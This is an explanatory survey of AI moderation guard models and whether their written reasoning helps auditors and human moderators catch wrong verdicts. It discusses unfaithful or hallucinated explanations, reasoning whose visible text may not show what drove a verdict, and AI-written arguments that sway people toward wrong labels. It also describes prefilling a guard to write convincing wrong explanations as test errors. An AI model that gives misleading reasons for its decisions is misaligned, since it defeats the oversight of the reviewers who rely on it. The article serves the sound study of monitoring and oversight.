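OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard lists two limitations: classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the model needs a lot of time and computing power. A separate, short section on hallucinated chains of thought warns that the reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. The launch post repeats the two limitations but not this warning.

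The warning matters because an auditor can't tell from the reasoning alone whether a hallucinated rule affected the verdict. Suppose the reasoning on the dog post cites a ban on "content that distresses pet owners", which the forum doesn't have. The model may have applied this rule, in which case the reasoning has exposed a real error. Or it may have ignored the rule and based its verdict on the forum's actual rule on threats. OpenAI doesn't say how often these hallucinations occur or provide a test of whether they affect verdicts.

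OpenAI did not train the reasoning directly. It says this was deliberate, because it wants people to be able to understand how the model reasons about policies, and it cites a paper that urges developers to consider how their choices affect the monitoring of written reasoning. If training had rewarded reasoning that looked good, the imaginary rule might have disappeared from the text while still influencing the verdict. Untrained reasoning is messier, but it may be more informative for that reason. ConsisGuard's training, by contrast, selected for reasoning that a judge model rated highly.

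Guard models make plenty of mistakes for auditors to find. In OpenAI's internal test, models had to classify each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller 43.6%. Their accuracy on individual policies was higher. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, for example, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each, but OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used.

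### REALGUARD writes its explanations on request

gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow to run on everything, and most decisions never get an audit. REALGUARD, by Liu and colleagues (not the team behind GuardReasoner), saves the cost of writing until someone asks for an explanation. It has two parts, a guard that decides and an audit decoder that writes.

The researchers started from the three GuardReasoner models, each of which judges whether a user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the chatbot's response is harmful. During training, they replaced the written reasoning with internal states, one task at a time, until no written reasoning remained. The finished guard computes up to six of these states for each conversation and stops early if it gives a probability above 0.7 that its reasoning is complete. The largest version takes about 57 milliseconds to reach its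 verdicts, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, and is slightly more accurate.

The audit decoder is a separate model with 1 billion parameters. It receives the task name, the conversation text and the guard's internal states, and writes explanations for all three tasks in about a quarter of a second. It learned from GuardReasoner's training explanations, which another model, Qwen3.5-27B, had shortened to the sentences needed to support the correct label.

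In this design, the researchers blocked the decoder's training errors from changing the guard. This protects the guard's accuracy, but its states, unlike LR-GUARD's, aren't trained to contain the information needed for an explanation. The decoder also never receives the guard's verdict. The verdict and the explanation are produced separately from the same states, so they can disagree.

Liu and colleagues measured the label recovery and acceptability of the explanations, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge model. They measured label recovery by having the judge predict the label from each explanation, then scoring its predictions by F1 against the reference labels. They measured acceptability by having the judge assess whether each explanation was broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgement on the task. An acceptable explanation could be brief or incomplete,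 but could not rely on the wrong evidence or contradict the conversation. The judge rated 86.45% of explanations acceptable for the 3-billion-parameter guard and 87.73% for the 8-billion-parameter guard.

People then rated 386 explanations by the same criteria. They agreed with the judge on the label in 95.6% of cases and on acceptability in 94.8%. Some of the agreement on acceptability would occur by chance, because both sides accept most explanations. If each accepted 87% at random, they would agree 77% of the time, so 94.8% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77. That is still good agreement, and it shows that Qwen applies the criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria measure what an auditor needs. The raters only read the explanations, so they could judge plausibility but not faithfulness.

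### Acceptable explanations from a model that never saw the guard

The most informative results come from versions of the decoder that lacked part of the usual input.

| What the decoder receives | Label recovery (F1) | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and states of the 3-billion guard | 83.87 | 86.45% |
| Only the states of the 3-billion guard | 81.42 | 38.13% |
| Conversation and states of the 8-billion guard | 83.86 | 87.73% |
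| Only the states of the 8-billion guard | 82.07 | 58.95% |
| Only the conversation | 82.25 | 83.75% |

When the decoder doesn't see the conversation, judges accept far fewer of its explanations but recover the label from them almost as often. The states seem to carry the guard's general judgement but not enough detail for the decoder to name the evidence. For the dog post, such a decoder might write that the author threatens to hurt a neighbour. A judge would recover the correct label, "unsafe", but reject the explanation because the threat is to a dog. Liu and colleagues point out that recovering the label doesn't guarantee a grounded explanation.

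Label recovery may be weaker still, because the judge also sees the conversation. Its instructions are to rely mainly on the explanation, but a model with 27 billion parameters can classify most conversations without help. The study includes no score for the judge given only the conversation, so some of the 81% to 84% may not depend on the explanations. The reference labels also appear to be the datasets' labels rather than the guard's verdicts. If so, an explanation that supports the correct label scores well even when the guard gave the opposite verdict, which is the kind of mistake an auditor is looking for.

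The last row is the strongest evidence against using acceptability to measure faithfulness. A decoder without access to the guard's states or verdict still writes acceptable explanations 83.75% of the time. Its explanations can match the guard's actual reasons only by coincidence, as can those from the separate component that Na proposed for LeanGuard, a fast classifier. Access to the states adds 2.7 points for the smaller guard and 4.0 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the states supply information about the decision. They may be right, but the comparison uses single training runs, so the gains could be partly due to chance.

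A stricter test would give the decoder the right conversation but the guard's states from a different one, as Islam and colleagues did with LR-GUARD's verdicts. If the explanation stayed the same, the decoder would be basing it on the conversation rather than the guard's states. Reporting acceptability separately for wrong verdicts would also be useful. Liu and colleagues state that usefulness for review does not establish causal faithfulness.

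An explanation generated on request is also a weaker audit record than one the guard wrote when it made its decision. REALGUARD runs again on the conversation to recompute its states before the decoder writes the explanation. If the operator has updated the guard since the decision, the new explanation describes a different model. The operator would need to keep the content, the policy, the exact version of the guard, its settings and the original verdict. Without these, the auditor can't tell whether a mismatch between an old verdict and a new explanation is an error or the result of an update.

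### An argument to check or a clue to the cause

An unfaithful explanation can still help an auditor, because it gives an argument for the verdict that the auditor can check. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks whether digoxin, a heart medicine, is fatal, and the chatbot replies that it is not, although an overdose can kill. REALGUARD labelled the response harmless, and the decoder's explanation was that it "provides factual information without any negative implications". An auditor can look up that claim and find that it is false, which leaves the verdict unsupported whether or not the guard relied on the claim. But an auditor who read the explanation without checking it would probably have accepted the verdict.

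The same applies to unclear rules. If the explanation for a decision is that an unnamed substance in a dog's bowl counts as a threat, the forum's owner may realise that the policy doesn't settle the matter, even if the guard was actually reacting to the word "damn".

Even the style of an explanation may reveal mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that labelled classroom conversations and explained each label. Correct labels tended to come with short, direct explanations that tied features of the text to the category, and the wording helped predict which labels were wrong. An auditor could use such signals to decide what to read first, even if the explanations are unfaithful, but the signals vary by model. Errors by GPT-5 and o3 were fairly easy to spot, while those by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder. Guards may also differ, and training that makes explanations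 more uniform could remove the signal.

Unfaithful explanations are hardest to defend when the auditor wants to know why the guard keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the guard wrongly removed 80 posts in a month, and 60 of the explanations cite the rule on threats, so the auditor recommends narrowing that rule. If the guard was actually reacting to swear words, the owner rewrites a rule that was fine and the wrongful removals continue. In this case the explanations are worse than none, because without them the auditor might have compared the 80 posts and noticed the swearing.

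To avoid being misled, auditors can count features of the posts as well as the rules that the guard cites. They can also treat each revision of the policy as an experiment. If the explanations cite the rule on threats, the policy's owner can clarify that rule and rerun the guard on the same 80 posts. If most verdicts stay the same, then probably either the rule wasn't the cause or the guard's verdicts depend little on the rule's wording. The second is a real possibility because LPG kept most of its verdicts even when researchers reversed the violated rule.

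According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on the same content. The policy's owner might clarify a rule, see 20 verdicts change and credit the clarification, when any rewording would have changed 15 of them. To check for this, the owner could also test a version that rewords the rule without changing its meaning.

*Case as Judge* also proposes a guard whose decisions are easier to trace. It stores past cases with their labels, and each case similar enough to a new post casts one vote. No language model classifies the post after the cases are found, so the list of cases that voted is, by construction, a faithful account of the vote. An auditor can correct a mistake by relabelling a case. However, the list doesn't explain why the system considered two posts similar or show members which rule they broke.

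### What teams have found by reading explanations

Few teams have published accounts of finding unclear rules in this way. The most detailed is in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small guard from the company Zentropi. The researchers needed policies so clear that independent readers would apply them identically, so they developed a method called binocular labelling.

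The team drafted a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same texts under both versions. The team read only the texts that received different labels and decided which label better fitted the original policy. They used these observations and SafetyKit's explanations to revise the wording, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

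On the forum, the reworded rule might ban threats to "pets" where the original has "animals". A post that promises to deal with the wasps under the shed would be unsafe under the original rule and safe under the reworded one. The explanations would identify the word that made the difference, showing the owner that the rule doesn't specify which animals it protects.

Here the disagreement between the two labels reveals the problem, and the explanation only helps to diagnose it. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report how many unclear rules they would have found without the explanations. The method also misses problems when GPT-4 misreads both versions in the same way, because the labels then agree and nobody investigates. The team avoided rules that require a reader to infer an author's intentions, which would probably exclude the forum's rule on threats as it stands. The finished CoPE guard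 returns only a 0 or a 1, so its auditors get no explanations.

Comparing two models can also reveal unclear rules. Majumdar and colleagues found that Qwen often labelled adult posts "porn" when Gemma labelled them "sexual" or "figurative", and each model tended to cite the rules for its own label. When the models were split between "sexual" and "porn", human annotators preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases, which suggests that Qwen was misapplying the rules. When they were split between "figurative" and "porn", annotators preferred Gemma's decision in only 62% of cases, which looks more like an unclear boundary. The citations showed where the models disagreed, but human judgment was needed to tell a misapplied rule from an unclear one.

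OpenAI recommends running a draft policy through gpt-oss-safeguard to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples. OpenAI names SafetyKit, Discord and other early testers, but doesn't report in its guide or launch post how many errors anyone found by reading the model's reasoning.

Auditors who have trusted labels can find wrong verdicts without explanations. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a set of expert-labelled examples that the company uses to compare moderation models and manage policy changes. A forum could do the same on a small scale. Its owner should set aside some labelled posts and not use them when revising the policy, because a policy rewritten until the guard gets 100 posts right will look better on those posts than on new ones.

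### Missed harm is outside the flagged posts

Suppose the forum gets 10,000 posts in a month and 200 of them break its rules. The guard flags 230 posts, of which 150 are real violations and 80 are mistakes. An auditor who reads all 230 explanations can find the 80 wrongful removals. But the 50 violations that the guard missed are among the other 9,770 posts, so the auditor won't find them by reading explanations of flagged posts.

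An auditor who checks only the posts a moderation system flags will not see the harmful posts it missed. Majumdar and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,000 posts from Bluesky, whose own moderation system combines automated tools and human moderators. Every post the system had flagged was harmful, but it had caught only 12% of the harmful posts. That figure is rough because the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts.

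Explanations of "safe" verdicts can help auditors, if they exist, because they may reveal under-enforcement or a bad reason for dismissing a threat. But in gpt-oss-safeguard's rule-citing format, a "safe" verdict comes with an empty category, so the auditor would need the reasoning channel. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, also describes an approach in which models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons only for hard ones. If such a system mistook a violation for an easy case, the auditor would have no explanation to check.

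Other posts never reach the guard. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard reviews in areas such as biology and self-harm, and it advises other operators to consider filtering too. If such a filter sends 90 of every 100 harmful posts to the guard and the guard flags 80% of those, the system catches 72 and misses 28. Auditors can read the guard's reasoning for 18 of the missed posts, but there is none for the 10 that the filter didn't send.

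The auditor therefore has to sample posts that nobody flagged, including those that the filter held back. A simple random sample is unbiased but inefficient. With 50 violations among the forum's 9,770 unflagged posts, a sample of 200 would contain about one violation on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Auditors can find missed violations by searching for posts similar to known ones. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar to ones Bluesky had moderated, and human annotators judged 34.6% of these unmoderated posts unsafe. This is a good way to collect missed cases, but it can't estimate their total number, and it tends to miss harm unlike anything the system has caught before.

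The number of people who saw a post also matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence at Pinterest as the share of a day's views that went to violating content. By this measure, one missed threat that 5,000 members read counts for more than 100 missed threats that nobody opened.

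If the guard reports a probability, the auditor can divide the unflagged posts by score. Suppose 770 of them scored between 0.2 and 0.5 and contain 35 of the missed violations. A sample of 200 from this group would contain about 9, which scales up to an estimate of about 35. The other 9,000 posts scored lower, and a sample of 200 from them might well contain no violations. Even then, the group could contain about 130, because a violation rate of 1.5% would produce an empty sample one time in twenty. The guard was most confident about these posts, so its explanations for them, if it wrote any, probably give the auditor the least reason to look again.

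## Do explanations help human moderators catch wrong verdicts?

A moderator working through a queue has seconds for each post, while an auditor can spend an hour on one puzzling group of decisions. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, the main purpose of explanations is to help moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. A moderator who glanced at each explanation and accepted every verdict would be fast and consistent, and accurate if the guard model is usually right, but would never catch a wrong verdict.

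### How overall accuracy can hide overreliance

Overreliance is accepting a model's verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance is overruling a verdict that is right. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, and a single accuracy figure combines both errors.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 posts on which the guard is wrong 150 times. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
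|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, of 850 | 748 (88%) | 808 (95%) |
| Wrong verdicts caught, of 150 | 90 (60%) | 60 (40%) |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 838 (83.8%) | 868 (86.8%) |
| Wrong verdicts missed | 60 | 90 |

With explanations, reviewers miss 50% more of the guard's errors. Accuracy still rises by three points, but only because reviewers make 60 fewer mistaken corrections to posts the guard had judged correctly. The forum's owner would probably keep the explanations because overall accuracy is higher.

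With explanations, moderators make 60 fewer mistaken corrections but miss 30 more of the guard's errors, so explanations do more harm than good if missing an error is more than twice as bad as making a mistaken correction.

Whether explanations help overall also depends on how often the guard is wrong. They raise reviewers' accuracy by 7 points when the guard is right and lower it by 20 points when the guard is wrong, so they reduce overall accuracy once the guard is wrong more than about 26% of the time (7 ÷ 27). Moderators often review only flagged posts, where errors can be that common. In the forum's month of 230 flagged posts, 80 (35%) were wrongly flagged. With the same acceptance and catch rates, reviewers would judge 78.3% of those posts correctly without explanations and 75.9% with them.

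To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to show two groups the same verdict and only one group the explanation. Many experiments instead compare people who see an explained verdict with people who get no AI help, so any difference could come from the verdict alone.

### The one experiment on professional moderators

For *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts from a research dataset, in three sets of 800. In one set, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw a "generic explanation", which was a general description of the rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw a "structured explanation", which used tags to mark the words in the post that named the target and the words that made the attack. For the dog post, the tags might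 mark "next door's dog" as the target and "putting something in its bowl" as the threatened act.

Generic explanations made no difference to speed. Structured explanations cut the average time per post by 1.34 seconds (7.4%), from 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, that saves about 18 minutes out of four hours. With structured explanations, 36% of the moderators were significantly faster, 52% showed no significant change and 12% were slower. The slower moderators had all started with structured explanations, so unfamiliarity with the posts may have slowed them down.

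The moderators' survey answers fit these results. Most (80%) looked at generic explanations only when in doubt, and 12% ignored them, while 60% consistently used structured explanations and 84% preferred them. Experienced moderators know the policy by heart, so they learn nothing new from a restated rule, but tags can help them find the words that matter.

In each set, the researchers also planted errors: 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on these posts. With 25 moderators and 80 harmless posts per set, each setting had about 2,000 judgements on wrongly flagged posts. That is enough to detect a drop of roughly three points if the judgements were independent, and a 20-point drop like the one in the invented example would have been obvious.

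This is the best evidence that explanations need not cause overreliance, but it isn't evidence that they help moderators catch errors. It is also weak evidence about the paragraphs that reasoning guards write. People made the explanations, because the best model available could produce structured explanations with an F1 of only 53%. The tags also only mark some words and leave the moderator to judge them, whereas a guard's explanation gives reasons for one verdict. The accuracy figures are uncertain too, because the researchers scored professionals against labels from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

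*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a similar pattern among staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They may have had information about the family that the tool lacked. A moderator who sees the same post as the moderation model lacks that advantage, unless the moderator knows the community better.

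No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a current guard model's explanations on professional moderators. The more recent studies use members of the public or experts in other fields.

### Highlighted words and edited tweets

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the explanation. The 283 participants were crowdworkers who all saw the same 12 tweets and knew that a classifier had flagged each one as anti-Asian hate speech related to Covid-19. Six of the flags were wrong. The researchers chose tweets on which the classifier was least confident, so these were hard cases.

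One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlights on the words that LIME estimated had most influenced the classifier's decision. A third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer flagged. The researchers wrote the counterfactuals by hand because automatic tools had produced distorted or unrelated sentences. They checked that each one changed the classifier's verdict.

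People shown highlighted words were more accurate than people shown counterfactuals, but the study reports no significant difference between either group and the group shown no explanations. It reports mean accuracies of 47.6% for highlighted words and 46.5% for counterfactuals. That gap is too small to match the reported effect size, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong. If the means are right, both groups did slightly worse than someone who accepted every flag, who would have scored 50%.

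The results on participants' wellbeing were clearer. Reading the tweets raised negative feelings by an average of 3.4 points without explanations and 1.7 points with highlighted words, on a scale that adds up six emotions. Perhaps highlighting let people decide without taking in the whole insult. People who saw counterfactuals agreed more strongly with biased statements about Asia afterwards than people who saw no explanations. Some of these edited tweets were still insulting, and the classifier's approval may have made the insults seem acceptable.

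Among participants who saw the counterfactuals, Asian participants reported more discomfort than non-Asian participants (4.1 points against 1.7) but finished the 12 tweets faster (257 seconds against 349). A company that assigned posts by speed alone could therefore give the most distressing work to the people it hurts most. These results need to be replicated because the study compared three groups on five measures, and about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance. Most of its significant results also only just passed the usual threshold.

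The counterfactuals were accurate about the classifier, since the researchers had confirmed that each edit changed its verdict. They were therefore more faithful than many explanations that guard models write, but they didn't help people reject the wrong flags. A counterfactual shows which edit would change the classifier's verdict, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the original content breaks the policy.

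### What happens when GPT-3 argues for a given verdict

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a written argument can change a reader's judgement. The researchers took 100 tweets and had GPT-3 explain why each one was hateful and, separately, why it was not. They then asked 2,400 American crowdworkers to rate tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with or without the explanations. The table gives the average ratings for the simplest prompt.

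| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Explanations arguing that a tweet was hateful raised the ratings of harmless tweets by about half a point, and explanations arguing that a tweet was not hateful lowered the ratings of both harmless and hateful tweets. GPT-3 wrote each explanation to argue for an assigned label, so the explanations could not show the basis of any verdict.

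People also moved towards arguments they thought were weak. When GPT-3 argued that a hateful tweet wasn't hateful, readers rated the explanation only 2.3 out of 5 for persuasiveness, but their ratings of the tweet still fell by 0.39. Asking moderators whether an explanation convinced them is therefore a poor test of whether it influenced them. Judge models that rate how acceptable an explanation is have the same limitation.

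Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged when the majority of three raters who saw an explanation chose a different label from an earlier group of three who saw none. The original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so two groups without explanations would also have differed on some of them. The study did not include a second group without explanations, so the 20% may overstate the effect. The shifts in average ratings are stronger evidence.

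GPT-3 is long out of date, and no published study appears to repeat this experiment on hate speech with current models. Newer models probably write better arguments for wrong verdicts, but they also give fewer wrong verdicts, and the effect on moderators depends on both.

### Fact-checking with right and wrong explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern as the invented example in a fact-checking experiment. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims about topics such as space missions and baseball were true, using one of five kinds of help. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages and gave the right answer on 78% of the claims.

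Participants were right 59% of the time without help and 74% of the time after reading an explanation. The effect of the explanations depended on whether GPT-3.5 was right about the claim.

| Help given | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for "true" and for "false" | 73% | 56% |

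When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted the wrong answer 65% of the time, worse than chance. Unaided participants got 51% of the same claims wrong, so only about 14 percentage points of the error are due to the AI. Without an unaided group, researchers would have attributed all of the errors to the explanations, even though many happened because the claims were hard.

Participants took 1 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages, with about the same overall accuracy. Showing both took 2.7 minutes and didn't significantly improve accuracy over the explanation alone. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so there was no sign in their reading times that they had noticed a problem.

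Some participants said they trusted an explanation because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. A guard that quotes a rule or a phrase as evidence could have the same effect. When people overcame a wrong explanation, they most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, one explanation called a claim false although every fact it listed supported the claim. Training like ConsisGuard's could remove such contradictions, and with them the clue that readers use most.

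Si and colleagues didn't show unaided participants GPT-3.5's verdict, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the verdict and the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to separating them, because it compared a language model's answers with and without explanations. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency, which supports the earlier finding about contradictions.

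*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on AI in a setting close to the triage that some platforms use. An AI rated the factual accuracy of sentences, and the researchers studied those it was not very confident about, which an operator would send to a person. People who saw the AI's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Explanations may therefore be most harmful in the hard cases where operators most want human judgement.

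These experiments confirm the main 2023 result with later systems, but they tested factual questions. Moderators may find it easier to reject a wrong explanation, because they can read the whole post and compare it with the rule, while fact-checkers often need outside evidence. The hate speech ratings in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggest that this advantage is limited, at least for people who aren't trained moderators.

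### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people chose the kinds of comment on which the model could act alone, instead of checking each verdict. For example, the forum owner might let the guard remove a post without review if the guard calls it unsafe and it contains "stab", but not if it contains "bowl" but not "stab".

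The researchers divided 240 crowdworkers into four groups and asked them to write at least ten keyword rules. In three groups, a rule applied only if the comment contained the keyword and the model predicted that it was toxic. The first group saw only the model's predictions for the comments they searched, the second also saw highlighted words, and the third saw both the highlights and a list of the 15 words that the model used most often. The fourth group had no model, and their rules reported every comment with a given word. Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and the other half worked with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate.

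With the rules, a larger share of the comments the model reported were toxic, on both Wikipedia and Reddit. The combination of rules and model also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was too weak.

Explanations didn't help people choose better rules. The list of common words let them write rules faster, since they could copy from it, but on Reddit it led to lower overall precision than the predictions alone. The list included a swear word that is a good sign of abuse in Wikipedia comments but a poor one on Reddit, where people also use it in friendly comments.

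The explanations in this experiment were close to faithful by construction, because one part of the model selected words from the comment and another part made the prediction from those words alone. The highlighted words therefore determined the verdict, though they don't show why the first part selected them. Participants still treated the words the model relied on as good grounds for its verdict. A faithful explanation doesn't show how often the model is right about similar posts, which is the information that helps someone decide when to trust it.

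This way of working saves labour because nobody has to check each decision, but comments outside the rules get no review. Lai and colleagues accepted this because many volunteer moderators can't review everything anyway. They had also run an unrestricted version of their model on a Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to turn it off because it reported too many harmless comments. No published study appears to repeat the experiment with a reasoning guard, which might allow rules based on meaning ("trust the guard on explicit death threats") instead of single words.

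### Showing arguments for both verdicts

Structured tags have the strongest evidence from professional moderators, but their measured benefit is speed. The best-supported way to reduce overreliance is to show reasons for both possible verdicts and let the reader decide.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, showing both arguments left the average ratings almost the same as with no explanation. The arguments had to be read in full to help. The longer versions averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants didn't scroll to the end of them. Excluding those 69 reduced the number of misjudged tweets. ARBITER argues each side in a sentence or two, which would suit a moderator better, but it also names a winner, which an operator would have to hide to match the experiment.

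*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of this remedy in moderation, and it studied members of the public who report illegal posts. The 450 participants, who lived in Germany, looked through a simulated feed of 12 posts and had to choose the provision of criminal law that applied to each of the two illegal ones. One group had no AI help. Another saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected.

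For one of each participant's two illegal posts, the researchers had the AI favour a wrong provision. The two-sided version still favoured that provision by giving it the strongest supporting arguments. The table compares the results with those of Si and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the share of wrong AI answers above which two-sided explanations produce higher overall accuracy.

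| Experiment | AI right, one side | AI right, both sides | AI wrong, one side | AI wrong, both sides | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% | 73% | 35% | 56% | 40% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 86.7% | 82.0% | 46.0% | 74.0% | 14% |

If the guard is wrong on 150 of 1,000 posts, the second row's figures mean that reviewers would be right about 81% of the time with either format, but they would miss 81 of the guard's errors with one-sided explanations and 39 with two-sided ones. With the first row's figures, two-sided explanations would lower overall accuracy by almost 9 points and reduce the missed errors from about 98 to 66. In the newer experiment, the 4.7-point gap between the formats when the AI was right wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers also couldn't show that the formats were equally good.

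Two-sided explanations probably do more harm in fact-checking than in moderation because GPT-3.5 could invent facts for the wrong side. It supported a false claim about a baseball manager with the false statement that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. A reader who doesn't know the rankings can't tell which explanation is false, but a moderator judging an argument about the dog post can see the words it relies on.

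In the newer experiment, the two-sided version also had no provision selected in advance, and that change alone could account for some of the 28-point gain. If so, an operator could get part of the benefit without writing a second argument, by listing the possible categories and selecting none of them.

Wrong suggestions misled the most people when the suggested provision was close to the right one, as Harassment would be for a threat on the forum. Two-sided arguments also helped most in these cases. Suggestions unrelated to the post misled fewer people, so two-sided arguments had less room to help.

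Choosing the right provision more often didn't improve people's written reasons or their choice of action. Trained coders rated the reasons participants wrote for each report about the same in all three groups, including the group with no AI. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of people with two-sided arguments still chose a severe action such as removal, against 82% with a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments also took longer when the AI was right, with a median of 236 seconds against 204. Moderators who spend 18 seconds on a post could not read two-sided arguments for every decision, so an operator would have to reserve them for borderline posts.

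Studies of other tasks give some evidence that contrasting explanations reduce overreliance on AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a debate format that showed two of the AI's outputs with contrasting judgements side by side seemed to reduce the overreliance that a single output had caused. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for checking AI answers, concludes that contrasting explanations may reduce overreliance but won't eliminate it.

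### Deciding before the explanation appears

Another remedy is to show the guard's verdict and explanation only after the moderator has decided. The moderator's first judgement is then independent of the guard, and the explanation works as a second opinion.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. Among people with previous experience of AI, written explanations gave the best results of the formats tested. Even so, when these people had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 36.9% of the time. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched 51.1% of the time.

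Suppose we apply these rates to the invented example, and reviewers first make the decisions in its "verdict only" column. They disagree with the guard on 192 posts, correctly on 90 and wrongly on 102. They then read the explanations and switch at the rates above, correcting about 52 of the 102 wrong decisions but abandoning about 33 of the 90 correct ones. They end with 57 errors caught and 93 missed, almost the same as if they had read the explanations from the start. The rates come from a different task, but the calculation shows that explanations can still persuade people who decide first to abandon a correct decision.

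Experts may be less easily swayed by AI. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI that rates teaching videos. Experts first rated the videos themselves and could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's, some of which contained errors planted by the researchers. Experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% of their 960 ratings where it was right. Where the AI was wrong, the study counted 17% of the revisions as misdirected, or about 11 of the 312 ratings. Deciding first seems to have protected these experts from most of the planted errors, though it also meant they took little notice of the AI when it was right.

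Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that interface steps that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion can reduce overreliance. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a survey, they tested this on decisions about nutrition in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) had people write notes correcting misleading social media posts before they received AI feedback and revised them. The study reports that engaging with counterarguments improved the results. However, the AI commented on the notes and didn't give people a verdict to accept or reject.

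Moderators can't judge a post without knowing the guard's verdict if their queue contains only posts that the guard has flagged. The owner would have to mix in some posts that the guard had judged safe, which would also help to find missed harm. Because moderators must first reach a decision unaided, the explanation can't save them time. It can only be worth using on posts where a wrong decision matters, or where the moderator and the guard disagree.

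### Planting errors in the queue

An operator can also put posts with known answers into the queue and attach wrong verdicts to some of them. This shows how many of the guard's errors the moderators catch, which ordinary accuracy figures don't. Calabrese and colleagues planted errors for this purpose, as did *EduPanel*. Planting errors might also keep moderators alert, since they would know that some verdicts are deliberately wrong, but neither study tested whether it helps them find more errors, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

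In *EduPanel*, experts noticed 29% of the planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. A forum that planted only obvious mistakes, such as a removal notice on a post about bin collection, would therefore overestimate how many errors its moderators catch. Planted errors need to resemble the guard's real ones, which are often on borderline posts. But people may disagree about the correct verdict on a borderline post, so several experienced moderators should agree on it before the owner uses the post as a test.

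The wrong verdicts also need convincing explanations. An operator can produce them with a guard model that gives its verdict before its explanation, by starting the model's reply with the wrong verdict and letting it write the rest. The moderators' decisions on these posts should not take effect, because a harmless member's post could be removed as a result of the test.

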